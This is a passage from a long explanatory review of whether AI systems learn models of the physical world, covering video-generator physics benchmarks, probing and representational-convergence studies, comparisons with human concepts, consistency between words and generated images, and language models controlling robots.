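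*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then used more varied and realistic scenes, with changing shadows and moving cameras. Each impossible event breaks one of four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through one another. Most models scored about 50 percent, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA may therefore have succeeded on the first IntPhys in large part because the scenes were simple. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced.

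The surprise test requires less of a model than the other tests, because a model can detect that a ball has vanished without being able to predict where it should have stopped.

### Speed and direction inside video models

Early in 2026, Sonia Joseph, Garrido and colleagues trained probes to read physical quantities from large video encoders. Speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers, but the direction of motion became readable only around the middle of the network. The encoders spread direction over many numbers in a circular pattern, and the researchers had to alter many of these numbers together to change the encoded direction. A physics engine, in contrast, stores direction in a few separate variables.

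Video generators are harder to examine in this way. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes current designs as "stateless" because they have no dedicated record of the scene that the network updates from moment to moment. The network can therefore keep track of a hidden ball only by using the earlier frames still available to it.

Finding a representation of speed inside a network would not show that the network has learned a law of motion. The video generators that Kang and colleagues trained must have extracted a ball's speed from its first three frames, because they continued familiar speeds almost perfectly. But when the ball's speed was outside the training range, they changed it. To test whether a network has learned the law, researchers would have to alter its representation of speed, as in the chess example, and see whether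 the generated motion changes as the law requires.

### Are the failures shrinking?

Supporters of video generators reply that these failures come from the training data and from judging a model by a single attempt, and that the failures are getting smaller. On the original Physics-IQ scale, the best score rose from 29.5 in January 2025 to 62.6 by mid-2026, according to Rädsch and colleagues. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues set the newer record with a method that uses V-JEPA 2 to guide a video generator. LeCun can claim some of the credit, since V-JEPA 2 predicts representations.

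Better data helps too. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Physis-Lang*, trained existing generators further on 183,000 real videos, more than half of them chosen because they showed processes that the generators handled badly. Captions explained the causes and effects in each video. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports slightly higher scores with another method. On the revised benchmark, the results were:

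| System | Reported by | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | Rädsch and colleagues | 29.1 |
| Grok Imagine Video | Rädsch and colleagues | 34.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | Lu and colleagues | 35.0 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Lu and colleagues | 40.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano, trained further | Lu and colleagues | 43.4 |
| Physical Registry, given an image | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | 43.6 |
| Physical Registry, given a video | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | 45.1 |

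The improvement is real but hard to measure, because Cosmos3-Nano has two reported scores 11 points apart, more than three times the gain from the further training. Prompts may explain part of the gap. In the Physical Registry study, a version with expanded prompts scored 43.6 and one without them scored 36.0, although Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point by expanding the prompts for Cosmos3-Nano. As with Veo's rewritten prompts, some of the physics in these videos may come from the language model that expanded the prompt. Lu and colleagues also refined their captioning method using a collection that included Physics-IQ videos, so the benchmark was not entirely new to their system.

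*GEOPHYS* (2026) describes a setup that generates 16 continuations of each scene and uses a verifier to choose one. As with Veo 3's best-of-ten scores, extra attempts make a success much more likely, and one success would show that the generator can produce the right motion. But the verifier has to recognize that motion, so the complete system may encode more physics than the generator alone.

A shortage of training data is harder to blame for failures with accidents, since the internet has many videos of people falling over. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps and stopped each one when the mishap became unavoidable. In one clip, a girl running along a sidewalk has just begun to stumble. Without further guidance, generators tended to return such scenes to a routine action. They came closer to what really happened when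 they also received a written forecast that a multimodal language model had produced from the same opening frames. The frames therefore contained the cues, and the generators could depict the mishap, but they didn't reliably predict it from those cues without the language model's forecast.

### What would count as having learned a law

Kang and colleagues propose that a model that has learned a law should make reasonable predictions under any circumstances, a standard few people would meet. In a 1980 experiment by Michael McCloskey and colleagues, many students thought that a ball shot out of a curved tube would keep curving. But no student would expect a ball to turn into a square because it was blue.

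A fairer standard is that a model's predictions should depend only on the quantities in the physical law, including outside the range its training covered. Changing a falling cup's color or the wallpaper behind it should not change the predicted time of the fall, but making the table four times as high should double it. After watching one object fall slowly on the Moon, the model should predict that the next one will fall slowly too. An engineer would also want the acceleration to be right, while for a comparison with people, the model's errors would only need to be about as large as theirs.

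Physics-IQ can't test the Moon case, because all its experiments took place in Earth's gravity. *InfiniteWorld* comes closest to testing it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's dependence on the order of the frames suggests that the model gets some information about unfamiliar laws from motion. But models only have to answer questions in this benchmark, while a video generator would have to apply the unfamiliar gravity to a new object in every frame it produced.

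## Do models represent the world inside as people do?

Two networks can both predict that a cup will fall off a table while representing the cup in very different ways. If predicting words, sights and sounds builds a model of the world, networks trained on different kinds of data should represent things more similarly as they improve, because all the data comes from the same world. Their representations should also come to resemble people's. LeCun's view suggests that such networks may group objects sensibly but fail to represent the quantities, such as force, that determine what happens next. People who think language contains most of what matters would expect a text-only model to represent things much as people do, except for things people rarely write down.

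### Comparing two sets of representations

Researchers can't directly compare the numbers inside two networks. One network may represent a cup with 1,000 numbers and another with 4,000, and the first number in one has no particular relation to the first in the other. Instead, researchers check whether things that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

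Suppose that a vision model processes photographs of four objects and a language model processes their captions. This table ranks the six possible pairs in each model, from most alike (1) to least alike (6):

| Pair | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and lampshade | 1 | 3 |
| Cup and jug | 2 | 1 |
| Jug and lampshade | 3 | 5 |
| Lampshade and flashlight | 4 | 2 |
| Jug and flashlight | 5 | 6 |
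| Cup and flashlight | 6 | 4 |

The cup's nearest neighbor is the lampshade in the vision model, perhaps because of its shape, and the jug in the language model. The models also disagree about the lampshade's nearest neighbor, but they agree about the jug's and the flashlight's. Their score is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5, where guessing would give 0.33. With more objects, researchers usually compare each object's k nearest neighbors:

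score = (neighbors that appear on both lists) / k, averaged over all objects

The score depends heavily on k. With k = 3 in this example, every object's neighbors would be the three others, so any two models would score 1. Other measures use all the distances. For instance, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Two models can score high on similarity without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.612 among trained language models and 0.864 among untrained ones with random settings. Networks of similar design process text in similar ways before training, so scores for trained models should be compared with scores for untrained ones.

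### Reading a fact out of a network

Comparisons of this kind give one score for a whole set of representations, while a probe tests for a single fact. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 photographs of cups, half upright and half on their sides. She runs each photograph through a network and records its representation, h. She then uses 1,500 of these representations to fit a simple formula, w·h + b, that is positive for upright cups and negative for cups on their sides. If the formula also sorts the remaining 500 correctly, the network's representations contain information about whether a cup is upright.

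A probe meant to detect fallen cups might detect puddles instead, if most of the fallen cups in the photographs had spilled. A complicated probe could also compute the answer itself, since even the raw pixels contain the necessary information. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare the results with those from the same probe on an untrained network.

As in the chess example, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the fact. To test whether it does, the researcher can push h in the direction w until the probe classifies a fallen cup as upright, then see whether the network's answer about a spill changes.

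Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the board from a small network that had learned to continue written records of Othello games. When they altered the network's representation of a disc, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Simple probes had done badly at telling black discs from white ones, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that they worked well at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher has described a fact differently from how the network encodes it.

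### Do vision and language models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Here, the shadows are images and text. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

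They also work out an idealized case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't, much as CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Under certain assumptions, the similarity of its representations of a and b will be, apart from a constant,

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If cups and saucers each appear in 1 percent of scenes, and appear together in 0.5 percent, this is log(0.005 / 0.0001) = log 50, or about 3.9. For unrelated things it is 0. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities would be the same in both, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities.

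Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with representations that language models had learned from text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colors as similar or different.

But most captions leave out most of the picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as a sentence does. The formula also covers only what occurs together, so it can't distinguish the two ways of wiring the lamps. Even complete convergence on these similarities therefore wouldn't give an AI the model of interventions that LeCun wants.

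In their main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbors across models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

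Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of this agreement is real and showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After the correction, measures of overall structure showed little convergence, but vision and language models still agreed about which items lie close together.

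An item's nearest neighbors depend on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may place the same few cars nearest to a given car because the collection has nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, agreement between vision and language stayed stable at every size. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

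Captions seldom mention details such as the camera angle, but this is probably not the only reason that vision and language models agree less with each other than vision models do among themselves. Koepke and colleagues tested descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions increased agreement at first, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. On the full ranking of pairs, agreement between vision and language models was then only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models.

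Findings also differ on whether language models still become more like vision models in how they represent things as their abilities improve. Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that agreement leveled off among recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement keeps rising with ability if the captions are good. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Ability at mathematics had no significant relation to agreement.

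With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP's own image and text encoders, but lower than the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their result concerns broad categories. It supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models with different training learn to group things into similar categories.

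Similar neighbors don't show that two networks use their representations in the same way. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by moving directions from one network to another. For each word, they calculated the change in a network's representations that would most increase its tendency to output that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the list of numbers the network uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the last layer, averaged over many inputs. The researchers then used 1,446 words to find a single rotation that turns the directions of Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text, into those of the visual part of Qwen3-VL.

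The rotation also worked for words the researchers had left out. When they took Llama's difference between "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. The change affected only the part of the image where they had added it. Qwen3-VL's training on pictures and text together might explain the match, but similar rotations also worked on image classifiers trained without text.

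This is stronger evidence than a list of shared neighbors because the borrowed direction changes what the network does. But it covers a limited kind of knowledge. The test on Qwen3-VL used 12 kinds of object, and every direction corresponds to a word or category name. Turning a dog into an elephant doesn't require a network to represent how an elephant moves or what it weighs.

### How people and models sort objects

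Nobody can read out a person's representations as lists of numbers, so psychologists infer them from choices. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The same task works on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million such choices from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, with a similar number from people. The choices covered 1,854 everyday objects, which were given to Gemini as photographs and to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

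A computer program then gave each object a weight on each of several dozen dimensions and adjusted the weights until they predicted the choices. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the more similar a pair is, the more likely the third object is to be the odd one out. Suppose the objects are a red cup, a white jug and a fire engine, with these weights:

| Object | Drink-related | Red |
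|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 1.5 | 1 |
| White jug | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.5 |

The cup and jug have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the cup and fire engine 1.5, and the jug and fire engine 0. The probability of picking the fire engine is e^2.25 / (e^2.25 + e^1.5 + e^0) = 0.63. Without the dimension for red, it would be 0.83. With enough choices, the program can therefore detect whether someone pays attention to color, without anyone specifying in advance that color might matter.

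Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people. Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions correlated strongly with a human one, compared with 31 of GPT-3.5's. People and both models sorted things by whether they were animals, food or vehicles. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black. The models had some narrower categories, such as frozen treats, headwear and livestock. Even when given photographs, Gemini relied more than people did on what things were and less on how they looked.

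The lack of color dimensions probably doesn't come from a general inability of networks to represent color. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* applied the same method to a vision network and found dimensions such as "green", "round" and "stringy". Gemini's encoder may have represented red too, but in a way that had little effect on the model's choices.

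A model's choices are also an imperfect guide to its internal representations. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model. Similarities inferred from its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but similarities taken directly from its vision encoder correlated at only 0.42. The humanlike choices must therefore have come largely from the language part of the model or from how it answered the question. There is some direct evidence of humanlike structure in language models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), the internal representations of a text-only Llama model predicted people's odd-one-out choices about pictures, though less well than people's own consistency would allow.

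### What seeing adds to words

If some knowledge comes only through the senses, text-only models should resemble people least on the features that depend on sensation and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated for how pleasant or exciting each word was, how much they experienced the thing by smell or touch, and how much they used their hands or torso with it. They gave the same rating tasks to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

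They then checked whether each model resembled individual people as closely as people resembled one another. There were 7 features without a direct link to the senses or movement, 6 for the senses and 5 for parts of the body. This table shows on how many of them the researchers found no evidence that the model fell short:

| Model | Other features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
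| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

This is the pattern to expect if language conveys whether flowers are pleasant better than it conveys what people do with them.

The evidence about images is weaker. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation explained about 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. The same measure explained 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's improvement to images.

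In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that language itself contains much sensory information, so linguistic and sensory information are hard to separate. They suggest extending the comparison to networks trained on sound or smell.

A model can resemble people on abstract features without understanding abstract concepts as they do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, using 21 language models, including some of the most advanced of the time. Rating "justice" for pleasantness only requires a number close to the one people give, whereas listing its properties shows which associations come up unprompted. The models differed from people consistently and by a large margin in the experiences they tied to abstract concepts. The study also examined the internals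 of two Gemma 3 models and found features related to sensation, inner states and social life. These models therefore seem to contain some of the relevant information, though they don't use it as people do when describing concepts.

### A lizard among the fruit

Vision models differ from people most clearly when comparing things that look very different. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that a system may identify hundreds of car models yet miss that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe an image classifier that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their colors, textures or backgrounds were similar.

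The researchers, whose work appeared in *Nature* in 2025, corrected several vision models using people's judgments. They first adjusted one large model, the teacher, to predict odd-one-out choices that people had already made. The teacher then produced judgments for a huge number of new image triplets, and the researchers trained the other models to reproduce them. To check the result, they collected new choices from people at three levels:

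| Comparison | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would give 33 percent, so the worst model did barely better than chance on very different categories. The corrected models could exceed the agreement between people because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, and individuals often differ from the majority. Two chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better uncorrected vision models, or slightly better. Learning from language as well as pictures was evidently not enough to make them group things as people do.

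The correction also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests, which covered four models and ten tasks in which a model sees only one labeled example of each category. A single picture of a lizard is a more useful example of an animal once the model places lizards near other animals. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that image classifiers often get wrong.

These results count against a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Before the correction, vision models with different kinds of training had quite dissimilar representations, which became much more alike after the models learned from human judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a very large model with varied training, which weakens a possible reply from Huh and colleagues that larger models with more varied training would have converged without help.

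### Good orbits and wrong forces

Groupings of objects show little about whether a network has learned why things behave as they do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined this with a network that had learned to predict the paths of planets. It did so very accurately. Newton explained these paths with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

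F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything equivalent.

They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalizes when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe reads a fact from the network's existing representations. The researchers trained the network further on a few examples, in this case the forces on planets at certain points, and then looked at its answers for other points. The number of examples has to be small because almost any network could learn about forces from scratch if it had enough of them. A network that already represents orbits in Newton's terms should need very few.

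The network's answers didn't follow Newton's law. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the answers, and it found one that made no physical sense. They also applied the method to Othello, where networks tended to treat different boards as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that an Othello network uses its representation of the board. The network may have organized its knowledge of the board around which moves are legal, since that is what it has to predict.

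Defenders of prediction can reply that the planet network did not need to represent forces to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses almost 80 years before Newton published his law of gravitation, and his description predicts a planet's path well. A network that represents ellipses has a model of orbits, though a limited one. It would be little help in predicting a spacecraft's path after the craft fires its engine and leaves its ellipse.

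In a more constructive reply in 2026, Ziming Liu, Surya Ganguli and colleagues found that a transformer with access to a long stretch of a planet's path learned to fit ellipses, but one restricted to the most recent positions developed representations of force. The failure was therefore not inevitable for a network trained on prediction. But the restriction reflects physicists' existing knowledge that a planet's present position and velocity are enough to determine its next movement. Someone training a network on videos of kitchens has no equally simple restriction to impose.

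Kepler's and Newton's accounts also show the limit of comparing representations. A network that had learned ellipses and one that had learned forces could place exactly the same orbits close together, and so get a perfect similarity score. The score would be good evidence that both networks would sort orbits in the same way, but it would not show which of them could plan the spacecraft's next maneuver.

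## Does drawing pictures or controlling a robot show more understanding?

Most people can recognize a bicycle, but many can't draw one that would work. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested this in 2006, some people drew the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Recognizing bicycles had never exposed this mistake, but drawing one did, and building one would too. Having a model draw pictures or control a robot may reveal similar gaps in its understanding.

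If predicting sights and sounds builds a single model of the world, a network that both interprets and generates images should describe a scene in words that match its pictures, and should need little extra training to act on that description. LeCun would expect that a model can draw well without knowing what happens when an object is pushed, and that robots need training on actions and their effects. People who think language contains most of what a model needs would expect drawing to help mainly when a scene is hard to describe in words, and a language model to direct a robot well if other software handles the movements.

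### Reasoning with drawn steps

To work out how many holes a sheet of paper will have after it is folded twice, punched once and unfolded, many people would sketch the sheet after each unfolding. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model also does better when it draws the steps in between. The researchers trained copies of BAGEL, an open unified model, on worked solutions to seven kinds of problem. Some copies learned to draw the scene as it changed. Others learned to reason only in words, either writing out the state of the scene as a grid of symbols or keeping no explicit record of it.

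Drawing helped on five of the seven tasks. In one of them, the model had to predict which hole a ball would enter after bouncing off walls, and it got 58 percent right with drawings. The other four were:

| Task | Words only | With drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Unfold punched paper | 27% | 39% |
| Keep track of objects as they appear, vanish or change | 40% | 67% |
| Work out the unseen side of a stack of cubes | 60% | 77% |
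| Judge positions from photographs of a room | 35% | 38% |

The words-only scores in the first three rows come from a web summary of *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*. The summary's scores with drawings match those that Wu and colleagues published. For the photographs of rooms, the whole gain came from two of the six types of question, which asked where an object or an area was in relation to the camera. Accuracy on the questions about objects rose from 47 to 61 percent. Drawing slightly lowered the scores on the other four types.

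Drawing brought no notable benefit in mazes or in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error in the answer ≤ reasoning errors + errors in the model's record of the scene

A picture of the half-unfolded paper makes the next step easier, so the model makes fewer reasoning errors, but it may draw the paper wrongly. In a maze, the model only has to keep track of one position, so a picture adds little beyond a pair of coordinates. BAGEL may not need to write the coordinates down. When the researchers hid them from its written reasoning, a probe could still read the position from the model's representations, almost perfectly after training on mazes.

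The researchers also argue that some knowledge is easier to learn from pictures than from text. About half of the cube questions required the view opposite one already shown, which is its mirror image. The copy that wrote out grids of symbols almost never got this hidden view right, even when the researchers ignored the colors, while more than half of the drawn views had the right shape. On the paper task, the copy that drew needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the one that wrote.

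The comparison somewhat favors drawing over words. For the changing objects and the bouncing ball, the researchers left out the copies of the model that wrote down the state, because BAGEL couldn't locate coordinates accurately without tools. The largest gain in the table is therefore over a model that kept no record. A language model that could run code might calculate the ball's path exactly. BAGEL also learned from correct drawings that the researchers supplied, so the study shows that a model can learn to use sketches, but not that models can sketch usefully without such training. Image generators without this kind of training did badly when they had to draw their answers to the *BabyVision* puzzles.

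Where words are enough, a stronger model can also do better without drawing than a weaker one does with it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99 percent of the Sokoban puzzles without drawing or special training, while BAGEL solved 39 percent with both. But Gemini scored only 26 percent on the punched paper. These results fit the view that language covers much of what a model needs, except for shapes and viewpoints. They also give some support to the argument from prediction, since BAGEL seems to have learned about mirror images from pictures and video before anyone trained it on cubes.

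### Recognizing a thing and drawing it

A model that uses the same knowledge for words and pictures should tend to succeed or fail at both together. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, the model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or generate a picture of him. In another question, the model is given a picture of three ducks and two other birds and has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them.

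This table gives BAGEL's results. The last column multiplies the first two scores, which is how often two unconnected systems with those scores would both be right if every question were equally hard:

| Questions about | Right in words | Right in a picture | Right in both | Expected if unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Following instructions | 59% | 76% | 46% | 45% |
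| Numbers | 17% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 36% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

BAGEL's correct answers in words and in pictures overlapped about as much as those of two separate systems would. If it had also answered correctly in words every question it drew correctly, it would have been right in both forms on 59 percent of the world-knowledge questions rather than 52. Errors in the automatic scoring, which agreed with people on 92 percent of a sample, could hide some connection between the two, but probably not a strong one.

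People can often recognize things they can't draw. Many readers would recognize Gabriel García Márquez in a photograph, but few could draw him. So Wang and colleagues also tried changing what a model knew. They trained three unified models on false facts, such as that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. A person who accepted the new name would use it both when naming the appliance and when choosing what to draw. But when the researchers trained a model to give the false answer in words, its pictures hardly changed. Training it on pictures likewise had little effect on its words. Slightly more carried over when they taught the models new facts instead of false ones.

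This is better evidence of separate knowledge than the difference in scores, but the experiment used only about 100 facts. Similar failures happen within language. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". The way further training changes a network may therefore explain part of the result, even if the network first learned words and pictures together.

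### The same physics in words and in video

In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked Nvidia's Cosmos 3 to predict the outcome of a simple physical event in words and then to generate a video of the same scene. For example, if a ball 6 centimeters wide falls 20 centimeters and leaves the floor at 0.9 times its landing speed, it should bounce back up 16.2 centimeters, or 2.7 times its width. They also used a cube on a ramp, a cube sliding along a table and a pendulum. The video prompt gave the sizes and physical quantities but not the outcome.

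In words, Cosmos 3 answered all 22 questions correctly. The researchers then made eight videos for each of 20 settings. In this table, a video counts as correct if its motion came reasonably close to what physics requires:

| Scene | Correct videos |
|---|---|
| Ball that should bounce | 1 of 24 |
| Cube that should slide down a ramp | 0 of 24 |
| Cube that should stay on a ramp | 24 of 24 |
| Cube sliding to a stop on a table | 2 of 40 |
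| Swinging pendulum | 0 of 32 |

Of the 120 videos in which something should have moved, only 3 were right. The perfect score for the cube that should stay still means little, because the cube stayed still in every ramp video, however slippery the ramp. On the table, a cube that starts three times as fast should travel nine times as far. In the videos it typically traveled about ten times its own width whatever its starting speed, and the two correct videos were at the speed for which that distance is about right.

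So Cosmos 3's written answers about physics do not match its videos. This may be because it could calculate an answer step by step in words, whereas the video generator had to work without that calculation. To address this, Zollicoffer and colleagues included the outcome in the prompt. On a slippery ramp, the cube still never moved when the prompt only stated that it would slide. It slid in three of eight videos when the prompt also gave the distance, and in six when the prompt specified where the cube should be at particular times. But when they asked for a pendulum swing four times as wide as the pendulum's weight, the typical swing was seven times that width.

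False statements in the prompt also affected the videos. A pendulum swung in six or seven of eight videos with accurate prompts, but in only three with a prompt stating that it would hang still. The prompt thus had some effect on whether an event happened, but little on how far anything moved. The video generator wasn't calculating the motion from the length of the pendulum or the friction of the ramp.

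Cosmos 3 is also only partly "one model". Developers trained it as a single network, but it has 31.2 billion parameters for understanding, another 31.2 billion for generation and only about 1.6 billion that both use. The generating part can use the other part's representation of the prompt, but the two may not share a model of friction. A network that used the same parameters for both tasks might do better. The study covers only the Cosmos 3 series. A smaller version failed in a similar way, generating videos in which the cube slid down both slippery and rough ramps.

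These inconsistencies would matter for planning. In the case that prompted the study, Cosmos 3 predicted in words that a robot's gripper would hold a small glass vial securely. In a physics simulation, the gripper did hold the vial and the arm lifted it, but in the video Cosmos 3 generated, the vial barely moved. A robot that used such videos to plan would reject a grip that works.

### Language models that control robots

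Robot control can also be tested without judging pictures, since the robot either gets the cup onto the table or doesn't. In November 2026, the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result in AA-Robotics-Sim, a test by Artificial Analysis (2026). It controlled a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With only 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 71 percent. The model could also have reached 61 successes by doing moderately well at every task or by mastering six and failing at most of the others, which would suggest very different things about what it understands.

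Astra produces only text, so other software has to turn its output into movement, and the results depend heavily on how much that software does. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. According to The Decoder, a study by Nvidia and three universities found something similar with models that write programs for robots. None of the 12 leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and they failed without human-designed building blocks. More computation and repeated attempts closed the gap.

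Success in the humanoid test therefore requires a model to choose suitable actions and respond to their results, but it does not necessarily require knowledge of how hard to grip or how to keep balance. Because the robot is simulated, the test also leaves out worn joints, dirty cameras and surfaces that behave differently from the simulator's. The most interesting ability for the question of understanding may be recovering from mistakes. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, used an agent designed for software engineering to control a robot without demonstrations. The agent improved its attempts as it would debug a program, by trying something, checking the result and revising. A model can do this even if it predicts the effects of its actions poorly, as long as it detects when a prediction fails and the failure does no damage.

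Google DeepMind trains its models more on movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google divides the work between two models. As SiliconANGLE explained of the previous generation, one model plans the task and the other turns the plan into motor commands.

The two models together ran a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96 percent, but notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted.

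The brackets lay loose in the bins, so the robot had to recognize each part, find a way to grasp it and keep track of the order. That is a demanding test of perception and movement. But the job was the same each time, with known parts and known containers, so it leaves open what the robot would do with an unfamiliar part or a spilled bin. Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these success rates for the new model and the one before it:

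| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep trash into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The improvement is rapid, but a robot with a general grasp of how objects respond to force probably would not do so much better with a lid than with a brush. One possible reason is that a lid can move only along one path, while a brush scatters many small pieces that each move differently.

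### Losing track of the building

None of these robot tasks requires much memory for places, but a robot that works in a building has to combine thousands of glimpses into one account of what is where. Thompson (2026), in *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether leading multimodal models can do this. Thompson gave the models sequences of images from simulated walks, like those a robot's camera would record, and separately varied the number of objects, the number of duplicates, the length of the walk and the change in viewpoint. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the walks became harder, while people stayed close to perfect.

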